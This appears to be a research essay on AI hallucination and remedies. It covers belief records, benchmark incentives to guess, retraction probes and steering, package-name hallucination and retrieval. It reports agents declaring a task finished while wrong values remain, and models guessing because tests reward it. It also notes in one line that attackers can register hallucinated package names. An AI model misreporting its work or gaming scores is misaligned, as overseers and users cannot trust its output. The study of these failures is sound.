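False receipts did harm whether they reported success or failure. When a receipt wrongly reported the failure of a step that had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the receipt correctly reported success. The receipts also differed in wording, which may explain part of this gap. Mismatches between receipts and the actual state also arise without tampering. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs in which an agent declared the grid finished, it had left a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed.

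AGM theory doesn't cover this kind of error, since a record can be consistent and still misdescribe the world. Deleting an agent's mistake from its history leaves the mistake in the grid, whereas contraction of a belief base is complete once the false sentence is deleted.

### Whose beliefs the record holds

Kassner and colleagues ascribe the beliefs in BeliefBank to the whole system, of which the language model, Macaw, is only a part. This seems right, because Macaw's weights never changed. On its own, Macaw still answers that swallows have gills, even when the system answers that they don't.

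Rules for changing beliefs over time fit a system with a separate belief record better than they fit a bare model. The system has a state that persists, and new information changes that state through the system's own procedures. Hofweber and colleagues' objection that an edit is something done to a model from outside therefore has less force. But the record alone is not K, the belief set in AGM theory. On the dispositional view, an entry in the record is a belief only if the system acts on it. A system that records the user's broken leg and then plans a bicycle commute doesn't clearly believe the leg is broken. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also warns that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its memory, retrieved text, summaries and weights, which makes AGM theory hard to apply.

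Some entries describe the user's beliefs, not the system's. *BeliefShift* tests whether seven models from GPT-4o's generation can follow a user's opinions on topics such as vaccines and politics over 10 to 50 sessions. Giving the models the five most relevant earlier sessions raised their average score for tracking evidence-based changes of mind by 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their average score for resisting drift, meaning change without new evidence, rose by only about 0.01.

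*BeliefShift* concludes that retrieval helps with memory but not with judgment. The drift score is weak evidence for this because its formula compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's belief moved, and in these sessions the user's belief was supposed to stay the same. The models also only estimated the beliefs of users in finished transcripts, so the study can't establish that the models pushed anyone towards an opinion.

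The distinction between the two kinds of entry still matters. "The user thinks this vaccine is dangerous" may be true even if "this vaccine is dangerous" is false, and a model that summarises a conversation carelessly can turn one into the other. Somebody may also plant a false entry on purpose. Nous, the memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), stores degrees of belief and limits how far information can shift them, depending on its source.

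The model's old tendencies remain in its weights, and a badly designed record can let them override a correction. Suppose Max Schrems's corrected birthday goes into a record like BeliefBank's with a weight of 0.7, while the model still gives the false date with a confidence of 0.9. The two dates can't both be true, so the solver rejects the one with the lower weight, which is the correction. To prevent this, the designers would have to give a documented correction more weight than the model's confidence can ever reach.

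## Which remedy corrects which kind of hallucination?

ChatGPT gave more than one wrong date for Max Schrems's birthday. Someone who has learnt a wrong date normally repeats it, so ChatGPT may have been guessing. If it was, it had no false belief that a record of his real birthday would need to overcome, and remedies designed for false beliefs may do little.

### Is a hallucination a false belief?

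The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that AI models produce "shameless guesses" rather than hallucinations. *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument as being that training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Some readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for false memories that a patient reports in good faith. The choice of word matters for belief revision because confabulating, unlike guessing, involves believing the answer.

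A model may hallucinate because it learned a falsehood, since any large collection of text contains factual errors. If it calls Napoleon short because most of its training text does, it will probably give the same answer to many wordings of the question and rely on that answer in other tasks. This kind of hallucination is the most like a false belief.

A model may also guess at a fact it never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Because the answer changed each time, an engineer would have no single false date to replace.

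Sometimes a model makes an error that it can recognise. For example, it may answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but answer correctly when asked where she was born. The model has the right information in its weights but didn't use it. Yang and Jia (2025) collected over a thousand such wrong answers in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*

Finally, a model may state a fact that is out of date. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) gives the example of someone who learnt that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. Xu classes such mistakes as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, but the model is still presenting a false statement as fact, and it doesn't help the user that the statement used to be true.

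These four cases don't cover every kind of hallucination. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. Correcting facts would not have helped, because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the right answer.

Asking the same question repeatedly is a simple first step in telling the cases apart. Guesses tend to vary between replies, while learned falsehoods tend to stay the same, although a model can also make the same guess every time. Asking about each part of an answer separately can expose an error the model is able to recognise. One reply may also mix several cases. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen included his real home town, so it had apparently learned something about him and made up the rest.

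### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce guesses even if the training text contained no errors. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are valid, and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Its mistakes on the test then set a minimum for the errors it makes when it writes:

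err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_test is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about somebody's birthday and can answer only with a date. One answer is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misjudges half the test, and δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This agrees with the actual error rate of a model that picks dates at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

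The model could avoid the error by always saying "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text, which is what pre-training rewards. Pre-training also keeps δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would be enough to improve its predictions.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the minimum error rate from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, a calibrated base model (one with only pre-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that a text with many facts that appear only once probably leaves out many similar facts, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*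 (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, covered a simpler case in which the model was not asked questions and could not say that it didn't know.

Companies then train their models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the guesses that remain on how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A student who takes such an exam should never leave a question blank. If the chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worth

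p − (1 − p) · k

points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero.

| Chance of being right | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 1 point | Wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If wrong answers cost nothing, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right beats abstention. If they cost one point, guessing pays only above 50%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only when the chance of being right is above t, so a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which looks like a slip.)

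They propose that the main tests adopt such penalties and state the threshold in each question. The same model can then be the best at both 90% and 50% by answering less often at the higher threshold. If the threshold is hidden, developers have to choose between fewer errors and more right answers. They think another specialised hallucination test would change little as long as the tests that companies advertise reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, might give some, but perhaps less than for a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

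This explains the incentive well, but it is weaker at explaining what happened to any particular model. A company can advertise its score on a test that rewards guessing and still penalise wrong answers in training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pre-training and less well after reinforcement learning. This shows that later training harmed calibration, but not that test scoring was the reason. Users' dislike of being told "I don't know" could have had the same effect.

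### Does the remedy work?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found in tests of verbal confidence that stating a penalty isn't enough to make a model abstain. Kalai and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on developers training models to respond to the penalty, as well as on testers writing it into the question.

The best evidence that developers can reduce guessing comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reports a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was also slightly more accurate. The new model thus guessed much less without losing knowledge. But it differs from the old one in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish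 which change in training was responsible.

The measure has an exact definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives recent rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models may not be real, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

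A high rate doesn't always mean many false answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A model that answered 20% correctly, 20% wrongly and declined the rest would have a rate of only 25% but would give its users far more false answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but that isn't a good reason to consult it on law.

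The rate also doesn't show why a model was wrong. A learned falsehood, a guess, an error the model could have recognised and an outdated fact each count as one incorrect answer. Calling all of them guesses assumes that the model lacked the right information and had some sign that it did. Training a model to abstain when its confidence is low won't stop it from stating a falsehood it firmly believes.

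Other tests give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4% later that day. The newer model does better in both sets of figures, as it does in Artificial Analysis's results, but the tests that produced 2% and 51% must measure different things.

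### Could the rate reach zero?

Xu argues that hallucination can't be eliminated in any system that deals with an open world, where new situations and tasks keep arising. Such a system has to generalise from past cases, and no finite number of cases guarantees that the next will be like them. Bertrand Russell's turkey was fed at the same time every day and expected this to continue, until the farmer killed it. Errors about facts in the training text can in principle be corrected, because there are only finitely many of them, but Xu holds that errors of generalisation can't be eliminated, because correcting the known ones leaves others that nobody has encountered.

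Xu considers two remedies. A second model could check the first one's answers, but it would also meet unfamiliar cases and make its own mistakes. Or the system could say "I don't know" whenever its training didn't contain the answer. That would make it useless, since a system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Xu would presumably reply that this program avoids errors only because it isn't intelligent. They are partly arguing about different systems, and Xu is right that any system that generalises will sometimes be wrong.

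But a system can be wrong without presenting a falsehood as fact. A turkey that was 99% confident of its next breakfast would also have been mistaken, but it wouldn't have claimed to be certain. Xu's argument rules out a system that generalises and is never mistaken, but allows one that says how sure it is and abstains when it isn't sure enough. No such system will judge its own confidence perfectly in unfamiliar cases, though.

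The argument also doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate. Xu discusses a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good data and suitable methods can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, and accepts that hallucinations become much rarer if future questions resemble the training data. Today's models hallucinate at rates as different as 4% and 59% on the same test questions. The limits of induction can't explain that difference, because they apply equally to all the models.

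### Errors that the model can recognise

Yang and Jia tested whether a model retracts a wrong answer, unprompted, when its own knowledge contradicts that answer. They took questions such as "Name a writer who was born in Oran, Algeria" and "Name a child of Joe Jackson", and collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They then asked the model about each answer separately, for example where the writer was born, and kept the wrong answers that the model's replies contradicted. Finally, they put each of these answers back after the original question and let the model continue.

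The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On the questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama retracted 26% of its wrong answers, OLMo 13% and Qwen 11%. On the questions about celebrities' children, Llama retracted 15%, OLMo 2% and Qwen 3%. The answers they did retract were usually wrong.

A model might fail to retract a wrong answer because it represents the answer as wrong without saying so, or because it represents the answer as right at that moment. To test these explanations, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers to general quiz questions, none of which involved retraction. On the new answers, the probe predicted correctness poorly but predicted retraction much better. When the model did not retract a wrong answer, its internal activity mostly resembled its activity for right ones.

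The researchers then changed that activity. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states after right and wrong quiz answers, and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer. Pushing the state towards "wrong" made all three models retract over 70% of their answers, and pushing it towards "right" almost eliminated retractions.

The push towards "wrong" works partly by keeping the model from stopping early. Llama normally ended its reply right after 74% of the birthplace and profession answers, so it had no chance to retract them. After the push, it almost never stopped there and often went on to give the person's birthplace, which exposed the mistake. Yang and Jia got some of this benefit by adding the word "is" after the answer, which made the model continue. The table gives percentages for Llama.

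| | Birthplaces and professions: wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified | Celebrities' children: wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.8 | 90.1 | 14.8 | 77.2 |
| With "is" added | 57.4 | 82.5 | 14.3 | 83.1 |
| With "is" and a push towards "wrong" | 97.2 | 50.3 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 84.5 | 78.2 | 90.3 | 89.9 |

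About half the answers in the test were correct, so the push made the model retract both right and wrong answers. The push changes what the model accepts without giving it any evidence, so it is useful only if something else has already identified the wrong answers. When Yang and Jia used a separate probe to decide where to push, Llama retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified.

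Fine-tuning worked better. The training examples added "is the correct answer" to right answers and "is not the correct answer" to wrong ones. After fine-tuning, the original probe's readings matched the truth more closely, so the model had learned more than new wording. Yang and Jia report these gains for questions of the same kind as those in the training data, which leaves open how far the gains extend to other kinds.

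These results support calling errors of this kind "confabulations" rather than "guesses", though the word "belief" should be used with some caution. The state the probe reads affects what the model does, so it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. It does badly on their criterion of accuracy because it is often wrong on questions the model can otherwise answer correctly. The same model can therefore treat "Hillary Clinton" as a correct answer and then contradict it when asked about her birthplace.

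Editing Clinton's birthplace would not help here, because the model already has it right. The model fails to use that belief in forming another. The three models are small, and Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often retract answers without being asked. The best current systems may therefore already use part of this remedy.

### Package names that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend software packages that nobody has written. When asked for Python packages to work with the tools of ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, Llama 3.1 8B named the real packages cffi and iris but also ecmwfr and pyeawr, which don't exist in Python. An attacker can register such a name, put malicious code under it, and wait for a programmer or an AI agent to install it.

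Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, treat package hallucination as a general failure to distinguish real package names from invented ones, rather than as a single false fact. A model can invent an unlimited number of names, so they can't all be corrected one at a time. Their method, BOUND, calculates which parts of the network most affect whether the model favours invented names over real ones. It adds small trainable matrices to the five parts with the largest effect and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training then makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, and penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

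They edited three models on 50 prompts at a time and tested them on hundreds of others. All the prompts were ones that had produced an invented name in more than half of five attempts, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. A name counted as real if it was in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, with a release before the end of the model's training data. These are averages over the three models on prompts outside the editing set:

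| Method | Invented names, % of all names | Answers with at least one real package, % | Time to edit, seconds | Size of the stored change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 80.5 | | |
| BOUND | 15.3 | 82.3 | 107 | 0.7 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | 27.5 | 78.9 | 124 | 14.3 GB |
| MEMIT | 41.4 | 80.6 | 193 | 588 MB |
| DINM | 23.6 | 47.0 | 13 | 127 MB |
| ROME | 31.5 | 22.0 | 395 | 98 MB |

The column for real packages is necessary because a model can avoid inventing packages by naming none. ROME reduced the share of Llama's answers with an invented name from 84% to 16%, but only 1% of the edited model's answers contained a real package. ROME and MEMIT were at a disadvantage because they attach a new object to a named subject, and a request for weather software has no such subject. DINM comes from work on making models less abusive.

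Liu and colleagues also had the models check their own suggestions, list the invalid ones and answer again, for up to five rounds. On the editing prompts, this reduced the share of answers with an invented name from 85% to 60% and roughly doubled the time per answer. With BOUND, the share was 21%.

BOUND's training on package recommendations carried over only partly to other tasks, reducing the share of invented names by 34% in installation commands and by 13% in generated code. Full fine-tuning did worse, and two of the three models then gave almost no real packages in their installation commands. BOUND had little effect on general programming ability, changing scores on a standard test of single attempts by at most 1.4 percentage points.

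These are good results for an edit, but the study counts any existing package as valid, even one that is useless for the task. Developers also keep publishing new packages, which the edited weights don't reflect.

### Looking the answer up

Before installing a package, software can check its name against PyPI and catch any name that isn't listed. Retrieval, which puts search results into the model's context, similarly lets the model use an outside record where a good one exists. It suits outdated facts especially well, because somebody can update a page the day a minister resigns. It also suits facts the model never learned.

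An invented package name passes a check against PyPI once an attacker has registered it. An edit that stops the model from suggesting the name still helps in that case, so the two remedies complement each other. A search can also return a false page, or one about someone else with the same name.

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that it leaves the incentive to guess in place. If the search finds nothing and wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing is still the model's best strategy. This matters most for people like Holmen, who have little written about them online. A search that finds nothing protects them only if the model then answers "I don't know". Search also doesn't help when a model miscounts letters.

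### Comparing the remedies

The table combines these results with those of earlier experiments on edits, synthetic documents and corrections in conversation. Training a model to retract has its own row because it is the only remedy in the table that makes a model use information it already stores.

| Remedy | Kind of error it suits | Reach | Durability | Side effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
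| Correction in context | Any error that the user has noticed | One conversation | Until the text leaves the context | The model may accept false corrections too | One message |
| Retrieval | Outdated facts, and guesses where a record has the answer | All users, if the search finds the right page | As long as somebody maintains the record | The model repeats errors in its sources | A search for each question |
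| Editing | A learned falsehood about one subject, or a narrow class such as package names | All users, but often not all wordings | Later training can undo it | Wrong answers to other questions about the subject, or fewer useful answers | Minutes of computing, plus tests for damage |
| Retraining on facts | Learned falsehoods and outdated facts with many consequences | All users, including in related tasks | Usually survives argument; later training can change it | Belief in other made-up things | About $80 of generated text per claim, plus training |
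| Training to abstain | Guesses | All users and potentially all subjects | Later training can weaken it | The model may withhold right answers | A round of training, and lower scores on tests that reward guessing |
| Training to retract | Errors the model can recognise | All users, so far shown only for similar questions | Unknown | The model takes back some right answers | A round of training on labelled answers |

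Retraining a model on facts also corrects its guesses about those facts, but it may encourage guesses about others. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. A developer who teaches a model thousands of obscure birthdays may also be teaching it to answer every question about an obscure birthday with a date.

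For the same reason, abstention training does little against learned falsehoods. A model trained on many texts that call Napoleon short will be confident in that claim. A strict enough confidence threshold might make it abstain, but would also block many correct answers with the same confidence.

OpenAI could ask ChatGPT for Schrems's birthday twenty times with search turned off to find out which remedy he needs. If the same wrong date kept coming back, the model would have something like a false belief, and OpenAI could edit it or retrain the model on the right date. If the dates varied, his demands for correction and erasure would call for different remedies. ChatGPT could give users the right date by reading a page that contains it before answering. Erasure would require the model to say it doesn't know his birthday whenever it has no such page, which an engineer can't achieve by deleting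 a date.

Editing and retraining on facts also depend on someone noticing the error, as Holmen did. Abstention is the only remedy in the table that could have prevented the story about him before anyone read it. It could also protect people who never ask a chatbot about themselves.
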